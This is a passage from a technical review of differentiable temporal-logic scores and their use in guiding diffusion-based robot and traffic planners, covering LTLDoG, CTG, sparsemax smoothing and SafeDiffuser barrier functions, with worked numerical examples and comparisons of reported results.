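Exact robustness has an awkward gradient because it depends only on the plan's worst step. Plan A's −0.5 comes from its third point, which sits at the exact centre of the disc. Every direction leads out equally fast from there, so no gradient exists. If the point moves to (2, 0.1), the robustness becomes −0.4 and the gradient points straight up. But the gradient for every other waypoint is zero, so following the gradient would move the third point off the path and leave its neighbours where they were. When another step becomes the worst, the gradient jumps to that step.

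For this reason most implementations soften the minimum and maximum. The common choice is the log-sum-exp form, with a temperature $\eta>0$:

$$\operatorname{smax}_\eta(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\eta\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{x_i/\eta},\qquad \operatorname{smin}_\eta(x)=-\operatorname{smax}_\eta(-x).$$

The derivative of the soft maximum with respect to $x_i$ is $e^{x_i/\eta}/\sum_j e^{x_j/\eta}$. These weights are all positive and sum to 1, so every time step receives some of the gradient, and the steps with the largest values receive most of it. As $\eta$ falls to zero, both functions approach the exact ones.

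LTLDoG uses this form. Feng and colleagues take their formula evaluator from Differentiable Temporal Logic, a toolbox that *Don't Pour Cereal into Coffee* (Xu, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) introduced for labelling the actions in cooking videos. In that work, the evaluator is used during training to penalize a neural network for output that breaks rules such as "no pouring water before taking a cup". Xu and colleagues prove that a positive score implies satisfaction only in the limit where the temperature goes to zero, but they set it to 1 in their experiments. Feng and colleagues don't report the temperature they used.

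At any positive temperature, the soft maximum is too high. When all $m$ values are equal, the excess reaches its largest value, $\eta\ln m$. Suppose a plan stays exactly 0.1 outside a region for 100 steps and the formula is "eventually inside". The exact robustness is −0.1. At temperature 0.1, the softened score is

$$-0.1+0.1\ln 100\approx+0.36.$$

The score is clearly positive even though the robot never enters the region. With 512 steps, the length of a plan in LTLDoG's largest maze, the excess would be 0.62. At temperature 1, the 100-step plan could stay almost 4.6 units outside the region and still score above zero. A temperature therefore doesn't carry over from one task to another, and 1 may still be reasonable for cooking videos, where the inputs are a network's raw scores rather than distances.

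The soft minimum is also inexact, but it never exceeds the exact minimum, so a positive softened score for "always not Passageway" still proves that the waypoints avoid Passageway. False positives come only from the soft maximum, which is used for "eventually", "or" and the choice of a witness in "until".

The sign of the score may not matter much for guidance alone. In the example above, the gradient still pulls all 100 points towards the region, with a weight of 0.01 each. The sign does matter for the step size, which Feng and colleagues say can be adapted in practice so that the plan remains valid according to the evaluator. It could also matter for their results, because they computed satisfaction values for the benchmarks during the tests but don't say whether they used exact or softened operators. If they used softened ones, the reported satisfaction rates could include some false positives,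 as well as some false negatives from the soft minimum.

### LTLDoG's rule for "until"

Feng and colleagues don't maximize over witnesses. If $f$ denotes the softened score and $k$ is the first step from $t$ on with $f_k(\psi)>0$, their rule is

$$f_t(\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi)=\operatorname{smin}_\eta\big\{f_t(\varphi),\dots,f_k(\varphi),\;f_t(\text{eventually }\psi)\big\}.$$

They adapted it from the toolbox's "weak until", which allows $\psi$ never to happen, by adding the last term.

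With exact minima and maxima, this rule nearly always gives the score the right sign. If any step works as a witness, so does the first step at which $\psi$ holds, because $\varphi$ then has to hold for no longer. The sign can be wrong because the rule requires $\varphi$ at step $k$ itself, while LTLf requires it only before then. For example, every plan that starts outside Kitchen and reaches it satisfies "not Kitchen until Kitchen", but the rule gives all of them a negative score. This error doesn't occur when the region to avoid and the region to reach don't overlap.

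The size of the score is less reliable. Plan D goes through (0,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3.01,0), (2,0), (3,1) and (4,0). It enters Kitchen by 0.01 at its fourth point and then returns through Passageway, which the rule allows after a visit to Kitchen. If the fourth point were (2.99,0), the plan would miss Kitchen by 0.01 and violate the rule.

| Fourth point | Standard rule | LTLDoG's rule, exact operators |
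|---|---|---|
| (3.01,0) | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| (2.99,0) | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Moving the point by 0.02 changes the standard score by 0.02 but makes LTLDoG's score jump by a whole unit, because $k$ moves from the fourth point to the last one and the stretch that must avoid Passageway then includes (2,0). A score of +0.5 therefore no longer means that the waypoints can shift by nearly 0.5. The jump also makes the gradient less useful. At (2.99,0), the smallest repair is to move that point forward by slightly more than 0.01, but the score depends only on the later crossing of Passageway, so following the gradient changes that crossing instead.

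LTLDoG's rule does have one advantage over the standard rule when both use log-sum-exp, which is that extra witnesses don't inflate its score. For example, a plan might go through (0,0), (1,1), (2,0.45) and (3,1) and then stay at (4,0), in Kitchen, for 20 steps. It cuts 0.05 into Passageway, so its exact robustness is −0.05. Under the standard rule, all 20 steps in Kitchen are equally good witnesses, so at temperature 0.1 the outer soft maximum adds 0.1 ln 20, or 0.30, and the score is +0.25. LTLDoG's rule has no maximum over witnesses, so it correctly gives about −0.05.

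The rule fails when the robot never arrives, because no step $k$ exists and the rule as printed doesn't cover that case. Xu and colleagues handle it by using the soft minimum of $\varphi$ over the whole sequence. If LTLDoG does the same, a plan that stays for 100 steps at (5.1,0), which is 0.1 outside Kitchen and far from Passageway, scores +0.36 on "not Passageway until Kitchen", because the false positive from "eventually" carries over.

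Small mistakes of this kind are easy to make. In Xu and colleagues' soundness proof, one step in the case for weak until requires $\varphi$ to hold only at some point up to $k$, but the rule requires it at every point. In 2025, *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* took a stricter approach. It defines a differentiable loss for LTLf, proves it correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, and generates the PyTorch code automatically, so the definition doesn't have to be coded by hand.

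### Smooth scores that stay sound

The simplest remedy is to subtract the largest possible excess, $\eta\ln m$, from the soft maximum. The result never exceeds the exact maximum, and the plan that hovers 0.1 outside the region scores −0.1 again. But some good plans now fail. If a plan goes 0.3 deep into the region at one step out of 100 and is far away at all the others, it scores about 0.3 − 0.46 = −0.16. Subtracting a constant also leaves the gradient unchanged, so for a formula like "eventually inside", a guided sampler that uses only the gradient would produce the same plans as before.

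Another option is to average the values, weighting each by its log-sum-exp derivative. An average can't exceed the largest value, so a positive score again implies satisfaction, and the plan that enters once keeps its score of about 0.3. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for differentiable STL, lists both this average and log-sum-exp as typical approximations. However, the average's derivative is negative for any value more than $\eta$ below the average, so for "eventually inside" the gradient pushes steps that are far from the region slightly further away.

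Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta developed mean-based robustness, which averages over all time steps so that each one counts. It keeps the sign correct by switching formulas depending on whether any value is negative. One version of "always" uses the geometric mean when all the values are positive, and otherwise the ordinary mean with every positive value replaced by zero. The resulting score is a poor measure of the margin, however. On "always not Passageway", Plan B scores 0.99, though its true margin is 0.5. Plan A scores −0.1 instead of −0.5, and would score −0.005 if its one bad step were among 100.

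A sound score can still put most of its gradient on steps that don't violate the formula, a problem that *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Suppose a robot goes 0.05 inside Passageway at one step and then waits 0.05 outside it for 200 steps. At temperature 0.1, log-sum-exp gives the violating step only 1.3% of the gradient of "always not Passageway". The other 98.7% pushes the waiting steps further from Passageway. Lowering the temperature would help, but the right temperature depends on the gap between the violating steps and the others, which isn't known before seeing the plan.

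Their replacement for the maximum chooses non-negative weights $p_i$ that sum to 1 and solve

$$M_\gamma(x)=\max_p\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

The second term is a penalty that favours spreading the weight. Without it, all the weight would go to the largest value and the result would be the exact maximum. The solution, known as sparsemax, is $p_i=\max(x_i-b,0)/\gamma$, with the threshold $b$ set so that the weights sum to 1. Values below the threshold get a weight of exactly zero. Damera and colleagues then shift the result by a constant so that it never exceeds the exact maximum, and build the minimum in a similar way. Each operator is too low by at most $\gamma/2$, however many time steps it covers, and the errors of nested operators add up to a total that doesn't depend on the plan. Because the score never exceeds the true robustness, a score of at least 0.2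 guarantees a true robustness of at least 0.2.

They also prove that if $k$ violating steps are worse than all the others by at least $\Delta$, those steps together receive at least $\min\{1,k\Delta/\gamma\}$ of an operator's gradient, no matter how long the robot waits. In the Passageway example, with $\gamma$ set to give the same worst-case error as log-sum-exp, sparsemax gives the single violating step about 10% of the gradient. With 11 such steps, sparsemax gives them the whole gradient, while log-sum-exp gives them 13%.

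In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to stay out of a red disc until it reached a green one. Damera and colleagues scored two trajectories, one that cut 0.015 m into the red disc and then waited beside it, and one that cleared the red disc by 0.3 m. They then gave the first trajectory to an optimizer that minimized effort while keeping the softened score at zero or above. The orders in the table set how heavily the generalized mean weights extreme values.

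| Score | Bad trajectory | Good trajectory | Gradient weight on violating steps, 3 s and 130 s wait | True robustness after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.015 | 0.300 | – | – |
| Log-sum-exp | +0.024 | 0.357 | 0.68, 0.19 | −0.058 |
| Log-sum-exp, shifted to be sound | −0.076 | 0.258 | 0.68, 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Generalized mean, order (0, 1) | −0.0001 | 1.69 | 0.043, 0.007 | under 0.001 |
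| Generalized mean, order (−10, 10) | −0.009 | 0.49 | 0.71, 0.60 | under 0.001 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 0.214 | 1, 1 | 0.087 |

With plain log-sum-exp, the optimizer made the violation almost four times as large, because the smoothed constraint already held on the trajectory that broke the rule. The two generalized means led to trajectories that barely satisfied the rule, as expected of a score that correctly shows whether a trajectory satisfies the rule but not by how much.

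The second test used a simulated seven-joint arm that had to stay out of a person's reaching zone until it picked up a part. Lengthening the task from 10 to 80 seconds cut log-sum-exp's weight on the violating steps from 0.22 to 0.04, while sparsemax's stayed at 1. Starting from a violating motion, the optimizer typically found a satisfying one after one or two updates with sparsemax and after 4.5 to 19.5 with sound log-sum-exp. The generalized mean of order (−10, 10) was just as fast as sparsemax, but it satisfied the rule by a smaller margin. After 100 updates on the 40-second task, typical robustness was about 0.17 with sparsemax and 0.01 with that mean.

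Sparsemax has drawbacks, which Damera and colleagues acknowledge. It rejects any plan whose true margin is smaller than sparsemax's own error, and in 3 of 32 runs on the 40-second task the optimizer never met the constraint. Because of the zero weights, a step just short of becoming critical doesn't affect the gradient until it crosses the threshold.

All of these tests optimized the robot's controls directly, using a solver that accepts a trajectory based on its softened score. A diffusion sampler that ends with an exact check does not need a sound score, but it still needs the gradient to reach the steps that break the rule. The results for long waits suggest that log-sum-exp guidance could be weak in this respect.

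## Steering the diffusion sampler with the score

A guided sampler follows the gradient of the score at each denoising step, which moves it towards plans that obey the rule rather than leaving this to chance. Robotics researchers used this method with temporal logic to control simulated traffic in 2022, two years before LTLDoG.

### Guiding simulated traffic

Engineers who test self-driving software in a simulator need other cars that drive like people but also follow instructions, such as staying below a chosen speed. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTG, a diffusion model guided by the robustness of STL formulas. Its training uses recorded driving but no rules, so a user can add a new rule later without retraining the model.

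CTG's network generates only a car's acceleration and turning rate. A simple model of vehicle motion then computes the car's positions from these, so the car can't jump across the road the way plan C jumps across Passageway. Without the motion model, the deviation from recorded driving rose from 0.36 to more than 3.

At each denoising step, the network supplies the mean of the next, slightly cleaner array. CTG moves this mean along the gradient of its robustness before adding noise, and it lets no action change by more than the step's noise scale $\beta_i$. It guides several samples in this way and keeps the one with the highest robustness. In a test with a speed limit, Zhong and colleagues separated the effect of guidance from the effect of this final selection (lower is better in every column):

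| Method | Speed-limit violation | Deviation from recorded driving | Cars that crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.380 | 0.396 | 30% |
| Selection only | 1.327 | 0.387 | 29% |
| Guidance only | 0.039 | 0.434 | 22% |
| Both | 0.019 | 0.359 | 16% |

Selection alone barely reduced the violation, but it halved what remained once guidance had produced good candidates. Taking five gradient steps instead of one at each denoising step reduced the violation slightly further, to 0.016, but made the traffic less realistic.

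Guidance can also make other behavior worse. With the rule "never leave the road", which didn't mention collisions, the measure of off-road driving fell only from 0.369 to 0.341, while the share of cars that crashed or left the road rose from 30% to 46%.

### LTLDoG-S: from Bayes' rule to the update

Feng and colleagues derive their guidance from the distribution they would like to sample, which is the model's own distribution of plans conditioned on the formula. Let $y=1$ mean that the finished plan satisfies $\varphi$. Bayes' rule gives

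$$p_i(\tau^i\mid y=1)=\frac{p_i(y=1\mid\tau^i)\,p_i(\tau^i)}{p(y=1)}.$$

The denominator doesn't depend on $\tau^i$, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_i(\tau^i\mid y=1)=\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_i(\tau^i)+\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_i(y=1\mid\tau^i).$$

The trained network already estimates the first term on the right. The second term is the ideal guidance. It points in the direction in which the noisy array becomes more likely to end up as a satisfying plan. Computing it requires an integral over every clean trajectory that could have produced $\tau^i$:

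$$p_i(y=1\mid\tau^i)=\int p(y=1\mid\tau^0)\,p_i(\tau^0\mid\tau^i)\,d\tau^0.$$

LTLDoG-S, the main variant, makes two approximations here. It replaces the whole integral with one point, the estimated clean trajectory from Tweedie's formula:

$$p_i(y=1\mid\tau^i)\approx p(y=1\mid\hat\tau^0).$$

The verdict on this one trajectory still has no useful gradient, so LTLDoG-S also replaces it with a weight based on the softened score $f$:

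$$p(y=1\mid\tau)=Z\,e^{f(\tau)},$$

where Feng and colleagues treat $Z$ as a constant. Taking the logarithm and the gradient leaves only $\nabla_{\tau^i} f(\hat\tau^0)$. The algorithm takes an ordinary denoising step and then adds this gradient:

$$\tau^{i-1}\leftarrow\tau^{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\nabla_{\tau^i} f(\hat\tau^0).$$

The user chooses the step size $\zeta_i$. Bayes' rule would set it to $(1-\alpha_i)/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$, because that factor multiplies the network's own term in the denoising step. A step size $\lambda$ times as large has the same effect as multiplying the score by $\lambda$.

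The program takes the gradient with respect to the noisy array, so it has to differentiate through the network that produced the estimate. This takes extra computation at every step, but it also helps with a weakness of exact robustness, which gives a gradient only at the worst waypoint. Suppose the training data held plans A and B in equal numbers. Their three middle points lie at $y=0$ in plan A and at $y=1$ in plan B, so the network learns that these points rise together. Even if the score depends only on the point in Passageway, its gradient then raises all three noisy points equally.

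### How far the approximation is from Bayes' rule

The same two plans show what the approximations cost. Let $w$ be the probability that the noisy array came from plan B. The estimated clean trajectory is then a mixture of the two plans whose third point is $(2,w)$, and its exact robustness is $w-\tfrac12$. With $c=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}/(1-\bar\alpha_i)$, the gradient for each of the three middle $y$-coordinates is

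$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\log w=c\,(1-w)}_{\text{exact conditioning}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\Big(w-\tfrac12\Big)=c\,w(1-w)}_{\text{LTLDoG-S}}$$

LTLDoG-S therefore applies $w$ times the correct push. This is nearly correct when the array is already heading for plan B, because $w$ is then close to 1. But when the array is heading for plan A with $w=0.01$, the push is 100 times too weak, even though steering is most necessary in this case.

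The soft score causes most of this error. At $w=0.01$, exact conditioning gives $0.99c$ and LTLDoG-S gives $0.0099c$. Even computing the full integral would give only about $0.017c$ if the weight $e^{f}$ were kept.

### Weighting plans is not the same as conditioning on the formula

A sampler that followed the weight $e^f$ perfectly would still return violating plans. Plan A has robustness −0.5 and plan B has +0.5. If they are equally likely beforehand, the share of plan B afterwards is

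$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.73.$$

Conditioning on the formula would raise plan B's share to 100%, but with the weight $e^f$, more than a quarter of the plans still go through Passageway. If plan A were 99 times as common as plan B, the weight would raise plan B's share only from 1% to 2.7%.

Multiplying the score by 10 fixes this problem. Plan B's share rises to over 99.99% when the plans are equally likely, and to 99.6% when plan A is 99 times as common. But the push in LTLDoG-S is then $10w$ times the correct one. It has a tenth of the correct strength at $w=0.01$ and nine times the correct strength at $w=0.9$, so no constant multiplier is right for both.

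A large multiplier also distorts the choice among plans that obey the rule. Suppose two such plans are equally likely, one with a margin of 0.5 and the other with a margin of 0.1. Conditioning on the rule would keep them equally likely. With the score multiplied by 10, the plan with the wider margin becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the other. As the multiplier grows, the samples concentrate on plans with the largest margins, even if the task doesn't require a large margin.

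Part of this distortion comes from treating $Z$ as a constant. Feng and colleagues define the probability of $y=0$ as $Ze^{-f}$, and the two probabilities must sum to 1, so $Z$ has to depend on the trajectory. Keeping that dependence gives

$$p(y=1\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+e^{-f}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2f}}.$$

With the score multiplied by 10, this weight is almost 1 for a margin of 0.5 and 0.88 for a margin of 0.1, so the two satisfying plans remain about equally likely. Plan A gets less than 0.0001. The push would also fade once a plan satisfied the formula comfortably, whereas in LTLDoG-S it continues. This correction requires almost no extra computation.

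Large steps can also move the array to places unlike anything in the training data, where the network's predictions are unreliable. Feng and colleagues show an infeasible plan that LTLDoG-S generated in a maze. They suspect the gradient was responsible, because it depends on straight-line distances to regions, not on which paths are realistic. CTG's limit on the size of each change can reduce this risk, but it also restricts how much the guidance can repair.

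### LTLDoG-R: learning the score from noisy trajectories

LTLDoG-S requires a differentiable labelling function. Such a function may not exist, for example when the truth of a basic statement depends on physics that nobody has modelled. For these cases, Feng and colleagues propose LTLDoG-R, which trains a second neural network to predict the score.

Training takes a clean trajectory from the dataset, computes its score for some formula, and adds noise to the trajectory. The network receives the noisy trajectory and a numerical encoding of the formula, and learns to predict the score by minimizing the squared error. A graph neural network computes this encoding from the formula's structure, represented as a graph. During sampling, the learned guidance replaces the gradient used in LTLDoG-S.

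A network that minimizes squared error predicts the average score of the possible clean trajectories, whereas LTLDoG-S computes the score of the average trajectory. If the data consist of plan B and its mirror image, every clean plan scores +0.5, so an ideal LTLDoG-R network would always predict +0.5 and would not steer the sampler. LTLDoG-S could compute an average trajectory that runs through the middle of Passageway and steer the sampler away from a violation that occurs in neither plan.

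With plans A and B, however, the average score is again $w-\tfrac12$, so LTLDoG-R pushes as weakly as LTLDoG-S when the array is heading for plan A. LTLDoG-R also needs training on many formulas in advance, and Feng and colleagues claim that it generalizes only to new formulas built on the same template. LTLDoG-S can take any formula whose labels it can differentiate.

LTLDoG-R may stay closer to realistic plans. Its network is trained on noisy versions of real trajectories, so Feng and colleagues expect its gradient to lead to trajectories with both a high score and a high likelihood under the data.

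### Why exact conditioning can be intractable

Better approximations may help, but no fast method can be exact in every case if one-way functions exist, as cryptography usually assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) study sampling from a diffusion model conditioned on a measurement, for example to reconstruct an MRI scan. They show that, under this assumption, there are cases where every algorithm takes more than polynomial time to sample with the condition, even though sampling without it is provably fast.

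A contrived example shows how this can happen with a logical rule. Suppose the first half of a robot's path encodes a random string of bits, with a left turn for 0 and a right turn for 1, and the second half encodes a one-way function of that string. A program can easily generate such a path by picking the string first and computing the rest. But if a formula prescribed every turn in the second half, a sampler that quickly found a path satisfying it would have inverted the function. The formula is a simple list of turns, so the difficulty comes from the distribution of paths.

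Gupta and colleagues show that rejection sampling, which draws samples and discards those that fail a check, is essentially optimal under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. If that assumption holds, no exact method that works in general is much faster.

These results concern the worst case. Ordinary paths around a kitchen don't encode cryptographic problems, so the results don't rule out a good approximation for a particular robot. But a designer can't expect one fast guidance method to sample correctly for every model and every formula.

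### What LTLDoG achieved in 2024

Feng and colleagues tested LTLDoG on random ordering rules in three simulated mazes. Each maze had six marked regions, and a typical formula required the robot to avoid region 3 until it reached region 5, then avoid region 2 until it reached region 0. They generated 200 formulas, used 80% to train LTLDoG-R, and kept the rest unseen. The table gives the share of plans that satisfied their formulas, before any controller executed them.

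| Maze and plan length | Formulas | Diffuser | LTLDoG-S | LTLDoG-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 256 steps | training | 31.1% | 83.8% | 56.3% |
| | unseen | 33.9% | 82.7% | 57.7% |
| Medium, 384 steps | training | 15.0% | 77.9% | 51.8% |
| | unseen | 11.6% | 68.4% | 43.3% |
| Large, 512 steps | training | 13.5% | 73.8% | 66.9% |
| | unseen | 11.6% | 66.6% | 57.5% |

Both variants did far better than Diffuser, and LTLDoG-S did best in every row. In the two larger mazes, LTLDoG-R satisfied about 9 percentage points fewer of the unseen formulas than of the training formulas. LTLDoG-S dropped by a similar amount even though it doesn't train on formulas, so the unseen formulas were probably harder, in which case LTLDoG-R generalized well within this family.

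Plan length also mattered. In the small maze, longer plans satisfied more formulas, probably because a detour to a required region takes extra steps.

On the simpler task of avoiding three forbidden blocks in the large maze, 99.0% of LTLDoG-S's plans and 98.8% of LTLDoG-R's succeeded.

Training the guidance network on true-or-false labels instead of real-valued ones lowered the rate about as much on unseen formulas as on training formulas. In the small maze, the rate on unseen formulas fell from 57.7% to 40.0%.

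The results differed on the second benchmark, PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position while the robot's tip avoids some regions or visits them in a certain order. The unguided baseline was Diffusion Policy, a widely used diffusion model for robot actions. Feng and colleagues report one satisfaction rate per method on this task, without separating plans from rollouts.

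| PushT task | Diffusion Policy | LTLDoG-S | LTLDoG-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding regions | 34.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Rules about order, training formulas | 22.9% | 28.2% | 69.3% |
| Rules about order, unseen formulas | 30.7% | 43.0% | 66.0% |

LTLDoG-S lost its lead on the rules about order. Feng and colleagues describe both variants as significantly better than the baselines, but LTLDoG-S gained only about 5 points on the training formulas, with a standard deviation of about 8 points for each method. They don't explain why it did so much worse here than in the mazes. Guidance also made the robot somewhat worse at its original job. On the avoidance task, the final overlap between the block and its target fell from 0.94 to 0.89 with LTLDoG-S and 0.84 with LTLDoG-R.

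PushT also shows how much guidance depends on the training data. The original 206 demonstrations were not varied enough to satisfy many different rules, so Feng and colleagues rotated and flipped them and added runs of a trained policy, for a total of 6,686 trajectories. Guidance can combine and adjust behaviours the model has learned, but it is unlikely to work if none of them comes close to obeying the rule.

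The training data for the simulations of two real rooms came from a simulated robot dog travelling to random destinations. One of the rules in the laboratory was "not Passageway until Kitchen". On rules about visiting places or the order of visits, LTLDoG-S produced plans that satisfied the rule 96.5% of the time in the laboratory and 66.7% in the office, where unguided Diffuser never succeeded. Over all tasks in both rooms, including avoidance, the rates were 85.8% for LTLDoG-S and 2.9% for Diffuser.

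### Guiding only the last few steps

CTG is slow because it computes guidance at all 100 denoising steps. Meng and Fan (2024), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, guide only the last five and compensate by training the model on more varied data. Their dataset of recorded driving contains only one outcome per scene, so they use an optimizer to create many more trajectories that keep the lane or change to the left or right. The diffusion model takes the desired manoeuvre and the rule's numerical limits as inputs. A second network, RefineNet, then corrects trajectories that still violate the rule.

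The model therefore receives the choice of manoeuvre before guidance begins, and the last five steps only need to make small repairs. Late guidance would probably work less well if the sampler still had to choose between going through Passageway and going around it. In the example with plans A and B, the gradient almost vanishes once the array has clearly converged to either plan.

Meng and Fan compared the methods on recorded scenes, using their own implementation of CTG:

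| Method | Trajectories that satisfy the rule | Scenes with at least one satisfying trajectory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion model | 5.0% | 54.8% | 0.08 s |
| CTG | 26.7% | 83.3% | 13.6 s |
| Their method without guidance | 44.2% | 78.2% | 0.17 s |
| Their method with guidance | 54.4% | 84.0% | 0.79 s |

In this comparison, RefineNet contributed more than guidance did. Another version, which trained RefineNet directly on the STL score, reached 57.3% without guidance, but its trajectories were less varied. Meng and Fan acknowledge that their method gives no guarantees.

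They also ran 26 difficult driving trials in which the car chose a new trajectory at every step. With guidance, 76.3% of the trajectories satisfied the rule, compared with 70.4% for CTG. Two trials ended in a collision, compared with three for CTG, a difference too small to show that either method is safer.

### Faster scores, learned dynamics and teams of robots

Guidance requires computing the score and its gradient many times during each run, so evaluation speed matters. STLCG++, the 2025 software library for differentiable STL, evaluates all time steps at once rather than one after another. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% in one programming framework and 85% in another, relative to an earlier library. However, this approach uses more memory, and for "until" the memory required grows with the cube of the trajectory's length.

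As a demonstration, Kapoor and colleagues guided a diffusion model with two formulas about staying in two regions for a while. In batches of 128 trajectories, 52.34% satisfied the formula with "until" and 62.50% satisfied the one with "and". The "until" formula had "eventually" on both sides, so a trajectory could satisfy it by visiting the regions in either order. Kapoor and colleagues give no rate without guidance, so these figures don't show how much guidance helped.

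Many newer robot policies generate only actions, so an STL formula about positions can't be checked directly on their output. CTG could compute the positions because a car's motion is easy to model. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) handle the case of a robot arm manipulating objects by training a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They apply this world model repeatedly to a proposed action sequence, compute the robustness of the predicted states, and pass the gradient back to the actions. After the last denoising step, they take a few more gradient steps on the finished actions.

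They tested this on a simulated arm that had to put a can in a box while keeping it within 5 degrees of upright. In 50 rollouts of each method, the original policy broke the rule 84% of the time and the guided one 4% of the time. Both always completed the task. As in the traffic test, drawing several action sequences without guidance and choosing the one with the best predicted score hardly helped, with violations in 82% of rollouts.

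The result covers one task and one rule, which requires the same thing at every moment. A rule about order is harder because the policy plans only a short stretch ahead. If Kitchen lies beyond that stretch, the score doesn't show whether the robot is making progress towards it. Zoellner and colleagues name such long-term rules as the main limitation and suggest predicting the next state of an automaton instead of the next state of the world. With their method, guidance can also exploit errors in the learned model and find actions that look upright only in the model's predictions. Diffuser avoided this danger by dropping the separate optimizer.

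Eappen and colleagues use the 2026 planner for robot teams to address another problem, which is that a plan can score well even if the robots can't follow it. Their guidance combines the STL score with a penalty for tracking error, which they compute by simulating how the robots' collision-avoiding controller would execute the plan. Because the simulation takes a lot of computation, they suggest adding the penalty only in about the last fifth of the denoising steps, when the plan is no longer mostly noise. They also rescale each robot's gradient to the same length, so a robot with a very bad score doesn't get an enormous update.

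With 32 robots, giving the tracking penalty its full weight instead of a thousandth of it raised the success rate by about 2% and shortened the time to finish by 17%, but more than doubled planning time. Eappen and colleagues' joint planner averaged at least 84% success with 32 robots, compared with below 79% for an extension of LTLDoG that plans for each robot separately and resamples failed plans.

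### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Work | What the rate measures | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, large maze | plans satisfying unseen rules about order | 11.6% | 66.6% (LTLDoG-S), 57.5% (LTLDoG-R) |
| Kapoor and colleagues | generated trajectories satisfying one of two formulas | not reported | 52.34%, 62.50% |
| Meng and Fan | generated trajectories in recorded driving scenes | 44.2% | 54.4% |
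| Zoellner and colleagues | simulated rollouts that keep a can upright | 16% | 96% |
| Eappen and colleagues, 32 robots | simulated runs that satisfy every formula without a collision | not reported | at least 84% |

The methods in this table were tested on different problems, so their success rates don't show that world-model guidance is the best or STLCG++ the worst. One task was to keep a can upright and another was to visit regions of a maze in the right order, and some of the maze problems may have had no solution. The rates also measure different things. A plan can count as a success without a controller executing it, while a run with 32 robots fails if any two collide. Eappen and colleagues also redraw failed plans before execution, whereas the LTLDoG rates include every plan.

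How success is counted can affect the result more than the choice of method. In Meng and Fan's tests, CTG scores 26.7% if each trajectory is counted separately and 83.3% if one good trajectory per scene is enough. Zhong and colleagues measured the size of violations instead, so their original CTG results can't be included in the table.

A fair comparison would run every guidance method with the same trained model, formulas, exact checker and computing time. It would also include unguided sampling with rejection, since a plain model can draw many plans in the time guidance takes to produce one. In Meng and Fan's driving test, CTG took about 170 times as long as the plain diffusion model but raised the share of trajectories that satisfied the formula only about fivefold.

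## Enforcing constraints at every denoising step

Under gradient guidance, the network's pull towards familiar plans can outweigh the rule and leave a waypoint in Passageway. A sampler can instead enforce the rule by correcting the array at every denoising step. It can limit how fast a waypoint may approach a forbidden region, or move each waypoint that breaks the rule to the nearest permitted place.

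### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions come from control theory, where they keep a moving system inside a safe set. A function $b$ describes the set and is zero or positive exactly at the safe states. For Passageway, it can be the distance to the edge of the disc, $b(s)=\lVert s-c\rVert-r$, which is negative inside. The controller may use any action that satisfies

$$\frac{db}{dt}+\alpha(b)\ge 0,$$

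where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the edge, the system may head towards it quickly. At the edge, $\alpha(b)$ is zero, so $b$ may not fall any further. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this condition to the denoising process. "Time" now means progress through the denoising steps, and the moving objects are the waypoints. An ordinary denoising step proposes a displacement for each waypoint, and dividing it by a small step length gives a proposed velocity $v_t$. SafeDiffuser then finds the closest velocities that satisfy the barrier condition:

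$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert u_t-v_t\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(s_t)\cdot u_t+\alpha(b(s_t))\ge 0\;\text{ for every } t.$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With a single forbidden region, it splits into a separate problem for each waypoint. If $v_t$ already satisfies the condition, it stays as it is. Otherwise the solution is

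$$u_t=v_t-\frac{\nabla b\cdot v_t+\alpha(b)}{\lVert\nabla b\rVert^2}\,\nabla b,$$

which changes only the motion towards or away from the region and leaves sideways motion alone.

For example, let the step length be 1 and let $\alpha(b)=b/2$. A waypoint at (2, 0.6) has $b=0.1$, so if the network proposes (2, 0.3), the waypoint may move down by only 0.05, to (2, 0.55). A waypoint already inside Passageway at (2, 0.1) has $b=-0.4$ and must move outwards by at least 0.2. If it always moves by the minimum, it goes to (2, 0.3), (2, 0.4), (2, 0.45) and so on, halving the remaining distance each time but never getting out.

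### What SafeDiffuser's theorem guarantees

Generation begins with pure noise, so waypoints often start inside a forbidden region. Xiao and colleagues therefore aim for what they call finite-time diffusion invariance, meaning that from some denoising step onwards, every waypoint is safe.

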